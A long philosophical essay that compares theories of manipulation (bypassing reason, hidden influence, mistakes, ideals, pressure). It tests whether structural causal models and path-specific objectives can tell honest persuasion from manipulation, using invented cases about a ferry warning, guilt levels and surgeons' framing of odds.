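This version gives good verdicts on Jones, who hides his cynicism, and on the interview candidate, whose aim is obvious to everyone. But when a teenager nags a parent for a new phone, the parent knows what the teenager wants. Adolescents who press a friend to smoke don't hide their aim either. Whitfield might answer that such people need only be able to deny their intentions plausibly. According to the encyclopedia entry, it is doubtful that nagging and peer pressure work, or count as manipulation, only when such denial is possible.

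### Influence that is not rational

Joseph Raz writes that manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". On one reading, the target still deliberates, but the manipulator introduces something non-rational into the process. A causal graph could then label paths through evidence as legitimate and paths through fear, liking or weariness as manipulative.

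This would count nagging and peer pressure as manipulation, provided that weariness and fear of rejection are non-rational. But it would also count graphic pictures on cigarette packets, and any appeal to the Golden Rule that works by making people imagine how they would feel in someone else's place. It would not count what Jones does, because his voters reason from what he says.

The table compares these verdicts with the ones most people would give. A false negative is manipulation that a theory doesn't classify as manipulation, and a false positive is acceptable influence that it does.

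| Case | Skips deliberation | Hidden influence | Hidden aim | Non-rational influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subliminal advertising (manipulative) | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Nagging (manipulative) | false negative | false negative | false negative | correct |
| Peer pressure (manipulative) | false negative | false negative | false negative | correct |
| Jones's speeches (manipulative) | false negative | correct if awareness includes his doubts | correct | false negative |
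| Graphic smoking warnings (not manipulative) | correct | correct | correct | false positive |
| Dressing up for an interview (not manipulative) | correct | false positive if the effect goes unnoticed | correct | false positive |

A defender of the last version could count some emotions as part of reason. Fear of lung cancer, for example, seems a sensible response to a picture of a diseased lung. But then the theory has to explain which emotional appeals are acceptable, and that is close to the question it was supposed to answer.

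Gorin describes officials who frighten the public through a compliant media so they can pass a security law that will strengthen their hold on power and enrich their patrons. The path runs from message to fear to choice, as it does for the smoking warning. People might be equally frightened in both cases, and the fear might affect their choices equally. The difference may be how much danger they actually face, depending on what makes an emotion faulty.

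### Interfering with responses to reasons

In some recent accounts, manipulation can work through the target's deliberation and is objectionable because of how it affects that deliberation. Jason Hanna suggests that manipulation, or at least some of it, is the intentional use of non-rational influences that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse". Massimo Renzo (2025) describes it as intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason.

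On Renzo's view, manipulators use the target's agency rather than bypassing it, by "intentionally exploiting our capacity to exercise our practical agency". This fits the Jones case, because Jones needs his voters to think. It also means that manipulation and rational persuasion both take the path through deliberation, so path labels cannot distinguish them. A subliminal message that skipped deliberation might not fit Renzo's description, because it would not exploit the viewer's capacity to make decisions.

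A structural causal model can represent deliberation getting worse if we add a variable R for what the target has most reason to do. We can then measure how often the target's choice Y matches R. In the ferry example, suppose only Tonya's safety matters, so she has most reason to stay home exactly when the crossing is dangerous. If Irving warns her only on dangerous nights, she always makes the right choice. If he never warns her, she always sails, which is right with probability 0.8. If he warns her every night, she always stays home, which is right with probability only 0.2.

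This measure misses people who do the right thing for the wrong reason. Suppose the ferry is dangerous, but Irving doesn't mention it and instead makes Tonya feel so guilty about leaving that she stays. Her choice matches R. To find out whether the danger affected her choice, we make the ferry safe in the model and leave her guilt unchanged. She still stays, so her choice did not depend on the good reason she had for staying.

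Definitions that require manipulation to worsen deliberation also exclude manipulation that helps people think. Gorin imagines a severely depressed patient who finds it hard to make the decision that fits her own considered judgment. Her doctor words the odds to nudge her towards that decision. Gorin thinks the doctor manipulates her and does nothing wrong. Others may feel this is not manipulation, so the case does not count heavily against Hanna.

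The measure also depends on what R contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that reasons can be objective or subjective, moral or prudential, among other distinctions, and argues that these accounts are hard to evaluate until their defenders say which kinds of reason matter. A parent who buys the phone to stop the nagging has responded well to their reasons if peace and quiet counts as one of them.

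In the ferry model, R included only Tonya's safety. Now suppose the crossing is safe, but Tonya has promised to look after her sick mother tonight, and Irving makes her feel guilty enough to stay. He has made her choice worse if R contains only her own interests and they favour the trip, but he may have made it better if R includes her promise. Because the equations for her psychology are the same either way, they cannot determine what R should contain, so the model is a supplemented one.

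Choosing between subjective and objective reasons can also reverse the verdict. In another of Gorin's cases, Jacques believes in God and is convinced that without God, life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, presents him with the strongest arguments against God's existence, hoping they will lead him to suicide. Jacques thinks them over carefully, accepts them and kills himself.

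If R depends on Jacques's own beliefs and values, James did not impair Jacques's ability to respond to his reasons. On the objective reading, R means the reasons Jacques really had, and James may have exploited a terrible mistake about what makes life worth living. Gorin finds that the objective reading explains this case better, though he later rejects it as a general account of manipulation. To apply that reading, a modeller would first have to decide whether Jacques was wrong about the value of a life without God.

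## Is manipulation a way of inducing mistakes, and can a graph represent a mistake?

If James manipulated Jacques, he did it by exploiting a mistake about what makes life worth living. Mistakes are central to several theories of manipulation, but these are usually mistakes that the manipulator tries to cause. In these theories, whether an influence is manipulative depends more on the state of mind it is meant to produce than on how it produces it.

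### From deception to bad reasons

In 1980 the political theorist Robert Goodin argued that manipulation is always deceptive. In a test quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he asks whether an interference is deceptive and whether it goes against the target's "putative will", roughly what one would assume the target wants. The deception can be subtle, as in one of Goodin's examples, where the American government renamed its War Department the Department of Defense. A country can only defend itself against a threat, so people who adopt the new name accept that someone is threatening them, perhaps without considering whether this is true.

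In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, an early draft of her theory, Barnhill objects that manipulation need not deceive anyone. She imagines that Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil. Her father, Mike, thinks she should save her money, but he keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. Janice feels so guilty that she cancels. She might understand exactly what he is doing and still feel guilty.

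Vance Kasten had already allowed for cases like this in 1980. In his view, manipulated people do something different in kind from what they intended because someone has misled them, and he included people misled into feeling inappropriate guilt. In 1995 Claudia Mills proposed that manipulators offer reasons they know are bad, disguised as good ones.

Mills's definition fits a dishonest argument well, but some manipulators don't offer reasons at all. Barnhill's example is a homeowner who bakes cookies before a viewing because the smell makes buyers more likely to bid, even though it is a poor reason to buy a house. She thinks this is manipulative, but that a bakery that puts its cookies by an open window is not manipulating anyone, because the smell is a good reason to buy cookies.

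### Falling short of an ideal

Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) offers a broader theory that covers both bad arguments and bad feelings. He compares the manipulator to someone adjusting three psychological levers: belief, desire and emotion. Each has ideals that people try to live up to, and acting manipulatively means trying to make someone fall further short of them.

| State | Ideal | Example |
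|---|---|---|
| Belief | It is true | A swindler poses as a police officer to get a woman to withdraw her savings |
| Attention | It goes to everything true and relevant, and nothing else | Iago distracts Othello with red herrings |
| Desire | It matches what the person believes they have most reason to do | Satan reminds the fasting Christ that he could turn stones into bread |
| Emotion | It is appropriate to the situation | Mary has to cancel a picnic, and Paul tries to make Peter angry with her when only sadness is called for |
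| Emotion's effect on attention | It makes things stand out only as much as they matter | Hansel sulks so that Gretel will give his wishes more weight, although it is her turn to choose the restaurant |

The same technique can move someone towards an ideal or away from it. A vivid description of starving children may bring a listener's sadness closer to what the situation deserves. A psychologist may use conditioning to give patients desires that match their own beliefs about what they should do. Noggle calls this kind of help "non-rational counselling" and concludes that no list of inherently manipulative kinds of influence can define manipulation. A path criterion is such a list, so his argument applies to it.

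His theory also provides a way to distinguish two appeals to fear, which the non-rational version of bypassing did not. Graphic smoking warnings bring people's fear closer to the level the real danger warrants, while Gorin's officials move it further from that level if they exaggerate the threat to get their security law passed.

Pressure is harder for the theory to explain. A teenager can nag a parent into buying a phone without giving the parent a false belief or an inappropriate emotion. Noggle acknowledges this problem in his encyclopedia entry, and in his 2025 book he tries to solve it by treating giving in as itself a mistake.

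### Barnhill's amendment

Barnhill thinks Noggle's account is almost right but too broad. She changes it to require success, since manipulating someone means affecting them. She also requires direct influence on the target's psychology, because a father who secretly drugs his daughter to make her agreeable does not manipulate her. She then excludes lying and plain intimidation, and admits that these exclusions look ad hoc.

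Barnhill's main amendment concerns self-interest. In one of her fictional cases, the political adviser Karl Rove persuades President George W. Bush to approve torture and invade Iraq by telling him that this would help him win re-election. Invading a country for that reason is far too selfish, and Rove knows it, so by his own standards he has made Bush's motives worse. Barnhill still thinks Rove has only given advice. Unlike Janice, whose excessive guilt leads her to neglect her own interests, Bush feels too little guilt and pursues his interests too eagerly.

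If a nurse flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart medicine, Barnhill counts that as manipulation, although it is good for him. The amendment therefore cannot say that manipulation harms its target. Instead, she asks whether the target falls short of the ideals in a way that is *typically* bad for people's own interests, or likely to be bad for this person's interests in the present context. Giving in to flirtation is presumably such a lapse, even if it helps this patient.

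A structural causal model could represent "typically" as the average effect of a certain kind of lapse on people's interests, but the modeller would still have to say what those interests are and which lapses are of the same kind. The amendment also depends heavily on the judgment that Rove did not manipulate Bush, and someone who thinks he did doesn't need it.

### Whose ideals count?

Noggle considered three standards for judging whether influence is manipulative: the correct ideals, the target's view of them, and the influencer's view. The target and the influencer may disagree about what is relevant. In an example Noggle adapts from a referee, two people compete for a third person's affection. One is a chemist who annoys that person by talking about work over dinner, so the rival brings up a new finding in chemistry. The chemist may be grateful for the information, but on Noggle's account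 the rival has still acted manipulatively.

Noggle chose the influencer's view, as Mills had. A person who sincerely says something false is not lying, and Noggle thinks manipulation should work the same way. He adds that people can obey a rule against manipulation only if they can tell when they are breaking it. Jason Hanna favours the correct ideals instead.

The two standards give different results for sincere zealots. Dunstan (2023), in *Manipulation and Influence*, describes a television preacher who has warned for ten years that the end of the world is near, and who sells her viewers rations, shelters and weapons. If she is a fraud, she manipulates them by either standard. If she believes every word, she is trying to make her viewers as frightened as she thinks they should be, so she is not manipulating them by the influencer's standard. But if the end is not near, their fear is unfitting,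 and she is manipulating them by the correct standard.

Noggle accepts this consequence. He says that a sincere racist who incites racial fear is not acting manipulatively, but that his racism may make his conduct worse than manipulation would be. Hanna finds this kind of answer hard to believe. He imagines a cult leader who recruits people with common cult tactics and sincerely thinks these tactics help recruits see the truth.

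Dunstan defends Noggle by looking at cults' tactics. Many cults use "love bombing", in which members shower a newcomer with exaggerated affection. A leader who knowingly uses it misleads recruits about how much the members care for them, whether or not he believes his own doctrine. This reply works for love bombing but not for the preacher, who may only be describing a fear that she feels herself.

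Dunstan also argues that too many people would count as manipulators under the correct standard. Scholars once taught their apprentices that health depends on a balance of four bodily fluids, and it seems absurd to call this manipulation. Hanna may be able to answer this objection, because he limits manipulation to non-rational means, and these scholars could have given evidence and arguments. He could still criticise the preacher if she persuades people mainly by frightening them.

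Barnhill suggests that people use the word "manipulation" inconsistently on this point. Her early draft refers to the manipulator's ideals, but the definition in her 2014 chapter, as quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, leaves open whose ideals they are.

### False beliefs

In the ferry model, Tonya has a false belief when what she believes about the crossing (B) differs from the truth (X). A structural causal model can represent this mismatch, but labelled paths can't.

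To compare the two standards, we need a variable for what Irving believes about the ferry, since he might now be wrong. Suppose he warns Tonya, intending her to believe him, and she does.

| | The ferry is safe | The ferry is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Irving thinks it is safe | manipulative on both standards | manipulative on the influencer's standard only |
| Irving thinks it is dangerous | manipulative on the correct standard only | not manipulative on either standard |

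The correct standard compares Tonya's belief with the state of the ferry, while the influencer's standard compares the belief Irving wants her to have with his own belief. A structural model can include the variables for both comparisons.

B ≠ X is a mistake because beliefs ought to be true, and that norm comes from outside the model's equations. A mismatch alone is not a mistake, since a person's age usually differs from their shoe size and nothing has gone wrong. The norm is the same for every belief, so it doesn't have to be set case by case. Noggle's ideal for desire is almost as easy to state, because it requires a person to want most what they believe they have most reason to do.

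### Guilt on a scale of 0 to 10

Emotions are a harder case. Barnhill contrasts Janice's cancelled holiday with a case where she has embezzled money from her employer. Mike keeps telling her that this was wrong, and she feels so guilty that she returns the money. Barnhill says this is not manipulation, because Mike thinks the guilt is appropriate. But Mike uses different words in the two cases, so someone might think the words explain why only one is manipulation.

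We can remove that difference with an invented example. Irving tells Tonya, "People are counting on you tonight," and her guilt about leaving rises from 1 to 7 out of 10. She stays home if it reaches 5. In one version, leaving would mean missing Irving's dinner party, and the fitting amount of guilt is 2. In the other, leaving would mean breaking a promise to look after her sick mother, who would be in danger with no one else to help her. Leaving would then be gravely wrong, so the fitting amount is 8.

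Let M = 1 if Irving says these words and 0 if he doesn't. In both versions, Tonya's guilt is G = 1 + 6M, and the graph is M → G → Y, where Y is whether she stays. His words add 6 points of guilt and keep her at home in both, so neither a label on the path nor a measure of the effect's size can distinguish the two cases.

What separates them is an ideal-response function, g(S), which gives the fitting amount of guilt in situation S. We can then ask whether Irving's words moved Tonya away from the ideal:

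|G(1) − g(S)| − |G(0) − g(S)|.

G(1) is her guilt if he speaks, and G(0) is her guilt if he doesn't. A positive result means he moved her guilt further from the fitting amount.

| | Dinner party | Sick mother |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt without his words | 1 | 1 |
| Guilt with his words | 7 | 7 |
| Fitting guilt | 2 | 8 |
| Distance from fitting, without his words | 1 | 7 |
| Distance from fitting, with his words | 5 | 1 |
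| Change | 4 points further away | 6 points closer |

By the correct standard, Irving manipulates Tonya in the first version and not in the second.

Adding a variable for whether Tonya's mother needs her would distinguish the two situations, but it would not determine how much guilt is fitting in each. Suppose a second modeller thinks Tonya owes her mother very little and sets the fitting amount at 2 in both situations. The two modellers would agree about everything Tonya feels and does, and about how she would respond to any intervention. No experiment on her could settle their disagreement, so g(S) is a second function that cannot be learned from the causal data.

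The ferry model already contains the danger that makes fear fitting, so fear may seem more factual. But the model doesn't specify how much fear is fitting when a crossing is dangerous one time in five. We can't simply derive that amount from a moral theory either, because a response can be fitting even if it is morally wrong. Dunstan's example is amusement at a sexist joke.

### Using the influencer's own ideal

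The influencer's standard seems to avoid this problem. Noggle describes a case in which Smith makes Jones very angry. To decide whether Smith acted manipulatively, we need to know how angry Smith thinks Jones is and should be, and how he expects his action to change Jones's anger. These are facts about Smith's mind, so a structural model can represent them even though they are hard to discover.

This standard can reverse both verdicts about Irving. If he thinks that anyone who misses his dinner party deserves 8 points of guilt, he is not manipulating Tonya in the first version. Noggle says much the same about children who sulk because they overestimate their own importance. If Irving thinks that Tonya owes her mother nothing and should feel no guilt, he is manipulating her in the second version, even though he leaves her feeling almost as guilty as she should.

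The sincere preacher does not count as a manipulator under the standard that is easier to express in a causal model. That standard also still requires some norms. Dunstan imagines a Casanova who thinks the ideal belief is whichever one makes a person most attractive. This Casanova persuades a friend to adopt a religion he thinks is false, because it will help the friend win over someone devout. If only Casanova's own ideals mattered, he would not have manipulated his friend. Dunstan avoids this result by saying that the ideals themselves, such as truth, are objective, and that only their application depends on the influencer's view. The modeller must therefore add those ideals regardless of what Casanova thinks.

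Expecting to lead someone astray is also different from trying to. According to *Manipulative Actions*, a manipulator must try to lead someone astray, but *Interpersonal Manipulation* objects that violating these norms is only a side effect of what manipulators do. For example, Irving may just want Tonya to stay and not care whether her guilt is fitting.

### Learning the ideal from people's judgements

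A defender of causal models might reply that we can learn the ideal-response function from human judgements. Researchers could describe many situations to many people, ask how guilty someone should feel in each, and fit a function to the answers. Noggle doubted the correct standard partly because nobody had a procedure for deciding which emotion a situation calls for. A fitted function would provide one without anyone having to write down the rules.

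This would be better than setting a variable called "manipulative" by hand. The respondents would judge how guilty someone should feel about abandoning a sick parent, without hearing anything about Irving. The causal part of the model would then calculate how guilty Tonya would have felt without Irving, how guilty he made her feel, and whether he moved her towards the respondents' answer.

But on this reply, the ideal comes from outside the causal model. The researchers would have to ask what people *ought* to feel, because records of what people do feel could give the wrong answer. Suppose guilt trips are so common in Tonya's town that people who miss a dinner party feel 7 points of guilt on average. A function learned from their feelings would give 7 as the fitting amount, and Irving's guilt trip would appear to bring Tonya exactly to the ideal.

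People's judgements can be wrong too, and the function would match the correct standard only if the respondents were right. If the preacher's most devoted viewers supplied the data, for example, it would classify the fear she spreads as fitting.

Respondents may also disagree about the ideal. Barnhill thinks that people argue about whether sad films are manipulative because they disagree about how sad viewers should feel. If half the respondents thought that Tonya should feel 2 points of guilt about the dinner party and half thought 8, the average would be 5, which none of them had chosen. Irving's words would then move her from 4 points away from the average to 2 points away, so the model would not classify his words as manipulative, although half the respondents would say that he had made her feel far too guilty. The researchers could keep the two groups separate, but then they would have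 to choose which group's ideal to use.

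## Can honest persuasion and manipulation travel the same causal route?

In the guilt example, Irving used the same words in two situations that called for different amounts of guilt. We can also keep the situation the same and change only the influencer. Perhaps an honest person and a manipulator can send the same message to the same target with the same effect. If so, no rule based only on the causal route from the message onward can distinguish the honest person from the manipulator.

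### The same-route argument

Let D be the part of a model from the message onward: the variables that the message affects, the arrows between them, and the functions and outside factors that fix their values. Suppose a path criterion depends only on D and the message itself, m. It might use only the labels on the paths, or also how strongly each variable affects the next.

1. Such a criterion gives one verdict for each combination of m and D.
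2. An honest influencer and a manipulator can share both m and D.
3. The criterion then gives both of them the same verdict.
4. Since only one of them manipulates, the criterion is wrong about at least one.

Step 1 follows from the definition of D, and steps 3 and 4 follow from the steps before them. The argument therefore depends on step 2, which the two policies in the ferry model illustrate. Under one policy, honest Irving warns Tonya only of real danger (M = X). Under the other, lying Irving warns her every night (M = 1). Tonya trusts both, so in both cases the effect of a warning on her choice is Y(1) − Y(0) = 1.

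| | Honest Irving (M = X) | Lying Irving (M = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a warning on Tonya's choice | 1 | 1 |
| Nights she stays at home | 20% | 100% |
| Warnings that are true | 100% | 20% |
| Effect of danger on whether he warns her | 1 | 0 |

The two men differ in how the warning depends on the danger, and that dependence lies upstream of the message.

Barnhill and others who distinguish lying from manipulation may prefer an example without a lie. In the working draft *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, Gorin imagines that David and Jack are both attracted to Susan. Jack is a committed Catholic who prefers to date other Catholics. David knows that Susan is Catholic too, and that she recently visited a synagogue only to discuss a charity fundraiser. He tells Jack that he saw her at the synagogue, hoping Jack will conclude that she is Jewish and lose interest. Someone who knew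 nothing about the fundraiser could say the same thing just to make conversation, and Jack would draw the same conclusion.

Path-specific objectives, which score an action as if a delicate state had kept its default value, have the same problem. If Irving's silence is the default and the designers declare Tonya's belief delicate, the objective holds B at 0, so in the calculation she sails and Irving earns 0 whatever he says. This removes his incentive to lie, but also his incentive to warn her of a real danger. If the designers don't declare her belief delicate, he earns 1 for any warning, true or false.

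A better payoff doesn't solve this problem. Suppose Irving earns 1 whenever Tonya chooses correctly, by staying on dangerous nights and sailing on safe ones. Without any label, honesty is his best policy because it leads her to choose correctly every time. With her belief held at "safe", every policy earns 0.8 on average, so he again has no reason to warn her. Designers who can write such a payoff don't need the label, and Farquhar and colleagues developed their method for cases where designers can't.

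### Finer variables and a longer route

A defender of path criteria might reply that the routes look the same only because the model is crude. Lying Irving's voice might waver, for example, and a more detailed model would include this. But a rule that relied on wavering voices would miss skilful liars. And if both Irvings send Tonya the same text message, any variables we add between her phone and her decision, such as attention or fear, will take the same values in both cases.

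The argument assumes that Tonya can't tell which Irving she is dealing with. A warning from honest Irving raises the probability of danger from 0.2 to 1, while one from lying Irving leaves it at 0.2. If she knew lying Irving's policy, she would have no reason to treat his warnings like honest ones, and over enough nights she might learn to stop doing so. The two Irvings share a causal route because lying Irving succeeds only while she responds to him as if he were honest.

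The defender could instead extend the route backwards to include the arrow from the fact to the message (X → M). Lying Irving can see the state of the sea, but he ignores it. If we draw this arrow only when the danger makes a difference to the warning, it appears in honest Irving's graph but not in lying Irving's. A rule that requires the arrow therefore classifies both cases correctly.

The rule fails for a spiteful Irving who warns Tonya only when the ferry is safe, so that M = 1 − X. She stays at home on every safe night and sails on every dangerous one. All his warnings are false, but his graph contains the same arrow as honest Irving's. The rule must therefore also require danger to make a warning more likely. This condition depends on the function as well as the arrow, so it requires a structural causal model.

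This requirement resembles Gorin's own theory, on which manipulation is influence that fails to track reasons. An influencer tracks reasons if what they do depends on whether the target has reason to think, feel or do what the influencer wants. In one of Gorin's cases, Carlos has had a worrying performance review, so he tells his boss Lucinda that her restructuring of the company's distribution system was brilliant. He believes it, but would have said it even if he had thought her work incompetent. A colleague could give her the same compliment only because he believes it, with the same effect. If we set both men's opinion of her work to "incompetent", Carlos would still praise her but the colleague would say nothing.

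### A liar who expects to be checked

In a harder pair of cases, both influencers warn Tonya only when there is danger. One is honest Irving. The other, the checked liar, would like to warn her every night, but the harbour office posts the sea conditions online, and he expects her to catch him if he lies. As long as the office keeps posting, M = X for both men, so their warnings depend on the danger in the same way.

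To separate them, we add a variable C, which is 1 if Irving expects a lie to be found out and 0 if he doesn't.

| | He expects a check (C = 1) | He expects no check (C = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest Irving | M = X | M = X |
| Checked liar | M = X | M = 1 |

The checked liar's rule is M = 1 − C(1 − X). If we set C to 0, honest Irving's warnings still depend on the danger, but the checked liar's no longer do. We could never find this difference in records from a town where the office always posts the conditions. To find it, somebody would have to convince Irving that the website was down and see what he did.

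People may disagree about whether the checked liar manipulates Tonya while the check is in place. Because she receives every warning she needs and no false ones, one could say he is only disposed to manipulate her. But if his motive is enough to make him a manipulator, a theory has to represent that motive, and C lets a structural causal model do so.

### Does every motive show up in a counterfactual?

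Changing one circumstance does not always reveal a motive. Suppose that if nobody could check the liar, Tonya's trust would move him to tell the truth. Setting C to 0 then leaves M = X, so he looks like honest Irving, even though only the fear of exposure actually keeps him from lying. To tell them apart, we would have to remove the check while holding his attitude to Tonya fixed, which means adding a variable for that attitude.

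Backup motives are even harder to model. Imagine two Irvings who warn Tonya of real dangers. Each cares about her and also hopes for a reward from her mother, and either motive would be enough. One acts out of concern and would act for the reward only if he didn't care about her, while the other acts for the reward and would act out of concern only if there were no reward. Both men would still warn her if we removed either motive, and neither would if we removed both. These counterfactuals can't distinguish the two men unless the model also includes a variable for the motive that actually moved each of them.

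If motives are states of mind with their own effects, a detailed enough model can probably represent any difference between them. But the modeller would first need to know a good deal about Irving's mind, because his warnings might stay the same whatever circumstances anyone could change.

Even a difference that shows up in a counterfactual may not be a difference between honesty and manipulation. Gorin imagines someone who plans to tell an outrageous lie in two months and, to get the target to believe it, spends the time until then giving the target sensible advice and sound arguments. The plotter would stop if he learned that the target would believe the lie anyway or would never believe it. Gorin finds it plausible that the plotter is already manipulating the target with each sound argument.

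By comparison, a doctor might give sound advice but stop if the hospital stopped paying her. Let W be 1 if the adviser has an outside incentive, let X be 1 if there is good reason for the advice, and let each be 0 otherwise. Both advisers then follow the rule M = W × X, but few people would call the doctor a manipulator.

A path criterion could separate the plotter from the doctor if the graph extended far enough in time, because only the plotter's advice leads through the target's trust to a false belief two months later. The criterion would not identify a plotter who fell ill before he could tell the lie, though the target might still feel manipulated on finding the plan in the plotter's diary.

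### When the warning is true

On a dangerous night, lying Irving's warning is true, and Tonya is better off for believing it. One might therefore say that he attempts to manipulate her that night but does not actually manipulate her, since he was ready to deceive her but happened to tell the truth. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* draws a related distinction between what it takes to manipulate and what it takes to be manipulated. It focuses on the target and defines manipulated behaviour as behaviour that an injustice explains. On this definition, technology can manipulate people without having intentions.

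The distinction gives a sensible account of the ferry. Irving's policy shows whether he is trying to manipulate Tonya, and the state of the sea on a given night shows whether he succeeds. But the distinction doesn't help a criterion that uses only the message and what follows from it. M, B and Y all equal 1 both when lying Irving gives a false warning on a safe night and when anyone gives a true warning on a dangerous one. The criterion must therefore give the same verdict in both cases, whereas on this reply Tonya is a victim of manipulation only on the safe night. The reply makes the verdict depend on the danger instead of Irving's policy, but the danger is also upstream of the message.

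A true message can still be manipulative. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) describes Anna, who is defending a strongly pro-choice position on abortion to Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would count against her position. She thinks he would be wrong to do so, and she deliberately avoids mentioning them. Everything she says is true, and she believes her conclusion. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation", provided that Bob has no compelling reason to expect her to leave such facts out. Jurors do have such a reason, because courts tell them that the rules exclude some kinds of evidence.

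Another speaker might use the same words as Anna and omit the same facts because she has only five minutes. Breakey does not count that as rational manipulation. With another hour, the hurried speaker could bring up the omitted facts, but Anna would still avoid them. A structural causal model can represent this difference too, but a path from the message onward cannot. Whether Bob *should* have expected the omission depends on norms of conversation as well as on what he did expect.

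### How surgeons state the odds

A surgeon who says that 90% of people survive an operation, rather than that 10% die, uses the same effect of wording as Dr. Rasmussin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions some evidence that the effect is real. In an invented example, 75% of patients agree to the operation when they hear the survival rate and 55% when they hear the death rate. Giving the survival rate instead of the death rate raises agreement by 20 percentage points, regardless of who chooses the wording or why.

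Suppose three surgeons each choose whether to tell a patient an operation's survival rate or its death rate. The first tosses a coin. The second gives the survival rate when she thinks the operation would be best for the patient and the death rate when she doesn't, and she is always right about this. The third earns a fee for each operation and always gives the survival rate.

| | Patients who agree, when the operation is best for them | Patients who agree, when it isn't |
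|---|---|---|
| Coin-tossing surgeon | 65% | 65% |
| Caring surgeon | 75% | 55% |
| Fee-seeking surgeon | 75% | 75% |

When all three surgeons give the survival rate, their words are the same and affect the patient's decision by the same route. Like the Irvings, the surgeons differ in what determines their choice of words.

The caring surgeon's wording depends on the relevant fact, just as honest Irving's warning does. Yet Gorin says that a doctor like her practises "paternalistic manipulation". If that is right, dependence on the facts is not enough to make influence honest. The surgeon tracks the patient's reasons in one respect, because she would change the wording if she thought it would lead the patient to a bad choice. But she chooses the wording only because it works, not because it helps the patient understand those reasons.

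The route from message to decision therefore still matters. Honest Irving tells Tonya the fact that gives her a reason to stay at home. The caring surgeon's two sentences state the same fact, so switching between them doesn't give the patient a new reason for or against the operation. A patient who knew the surgeon's habit could treat her mention of the survival rate as a recommendation, but the surgeon could have made that recommendation openly. A test for honest influence might require that the message depend on the right facts and that it influence the decision by making those facts known. A structural causal model can represent both conditions, but someone still has to decide which facts are the right ones.

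### Is some framing inevitable?

Some defenders of nudges, as the doctor's case showed, excuse deliberate wording on the ground that surgeons have to state the odds somehow. Douglas (2022), in *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too*, sets out a general argument of this type, though its conclusion is about wronging people and not specifically about manipulation:

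1. Every influence that the intervention exerts on people's choices is of a kind that would have been present without it.
2. If that is so, the intervention does not wrong them.
3. Therefore, the intervention does not wrong them.

In the ferry model, an honest warning and a lie can work in the same way. This gives us reason to doubt that two influences of the same kind deserve the same verdict. The argument that deliberate framing must be innocent because accidental framing is innocent depends on that assumption.

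The crowded-train case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is a counterexample to the second premise. A passenger pushes a rival out of the door of a crowded train, and this wrongs the rival even though some bumping was inevitable. A lurch of the train could have thrown him out just as surely, but then nobody would have wronged him.

This case shows that inevitability doesn't by itself excuse deliberate influence, which is all the entry claims. It doesn't show that surgeons who choose their wording are manipulators. The passenger could have travelled without aiming at anyone, but a surgeon who knows how the wording affects patients will know the effect of whichever sentence she chooses. She can avoid steering the patient by tossing a coin or by always giving both figures in a fixed order. If she does neither, her reasons for choosing a sentence seem relevant in a way that the passenger's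 need to travel was not.

Doctors in neonatal intensive care face the same problem when they present parents with a choice between active treatment and comfort care. *Neonatology in Austria* calls the presentation "choice architecture" if nobody has deliberately shaped it and "nudging" if somebody has. Parents might hear the same positive description in either case.

Douglas considers two differences between nudges and the influences they replace. The first is intention. Douglas quotes the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, who argue that deliberately shaping choices "imposes the will of one agent on another", even if people would have chosen just as badly without it. The second is direction. Suppose a customer prefers unhealthy food, and a cafeteria's old layout happened to make it prominent. If the staff move the salads to eye level, the layout now works against his preference.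 He would have faced some layout anyway, but not necessarily one that pushed him toward salad.

Defenders of nudges can reply that these differences don't always matter morally. Douglas argues that this reply would also excuse something most people would find much more troubling. He imagines a cafeteria that sprays a safe drug into the air to give customers a mild desire for the flavours of vegetables. Hormones already affect thirst and low blood sugar already makes people hungry, so the spray merely replaces some accidental chemical influences with deliberate ones. If the reply justifies placing salads at eye level, it seems to justify the spray too.

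Airborne drugs could be called a new kind of influence, but any two influences differ in some way, even if only in who arranged the food or on which day. To make the defence usable, Douglas assumes that a difference counts as a difference in kind only if it makes the new influence more morally problematic than the old one. On that assumption, deciding whether two influences are of the same kind requires a moral judgment that we cannot make just by comparing their causal routes.

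## When is pressure manipulative, and what is it measured against?

A surgeon who chooses between two true sentences changes how a patient sees an operation, but doesn't change the patient's options. If Irving threatens to end his friendship with Tonya, he makes one of her options worse. He can do this without hiding anything or saying anything false, and she may understand him fully. Nagging works in a similar way, because the parent faces another argument about the phone after each refusal. Theories of hidden influence and trickery have trouble accounting for both tactics, so some philosophers explain them as pressure.

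### Between persuasion and coercion

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early account of this kind in their 1986 book on informed consent. In one of their cases, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, a patient isn't convinced that he should take a drug. His doctor makes it clear that she will be upset if he refuses, and he agrees because he wants to stay on good terms with her. Faden, Beauchamp and King count cases like this, which fall between persuasion and coercion, as manipulation. The doctor hasn't persuaded the patient that the drug is best, but he could still refuse, though it would be awkward.

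Joel Feinberg also ranks ways of getting people to act by how much force they involve, from physical compulsion to simple requests, with manipulation between coercive pressure and persuasion. For Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, influence becomes manipulative when the influencer stops trying to convince the target in good faith and deliberately puts pressure on motives he thinks he can exploit. It becomes coercive when the incentives are so strong that no rational person could reasonably be expected to resist them.

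A structural causal model can represent the amount of pressure on someone. Suppose the ferry trip is worth 5 to Tonya and Irving attaches a penalty c to taking it. She sails if c is below 5 and stays at home if it is above 5. But Kligman and Culver's distinction between manipulation and coercion depends on what we can reasonably expect of people, and the equations for Tonya's choices don't determine that.

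The lower end of the scale also poses a problem. In *Coercion*, Kiener mentions an employer who tells a worker to do the job or be fired. This puts the worker under considerable pressure, but few people would call it manipulation.

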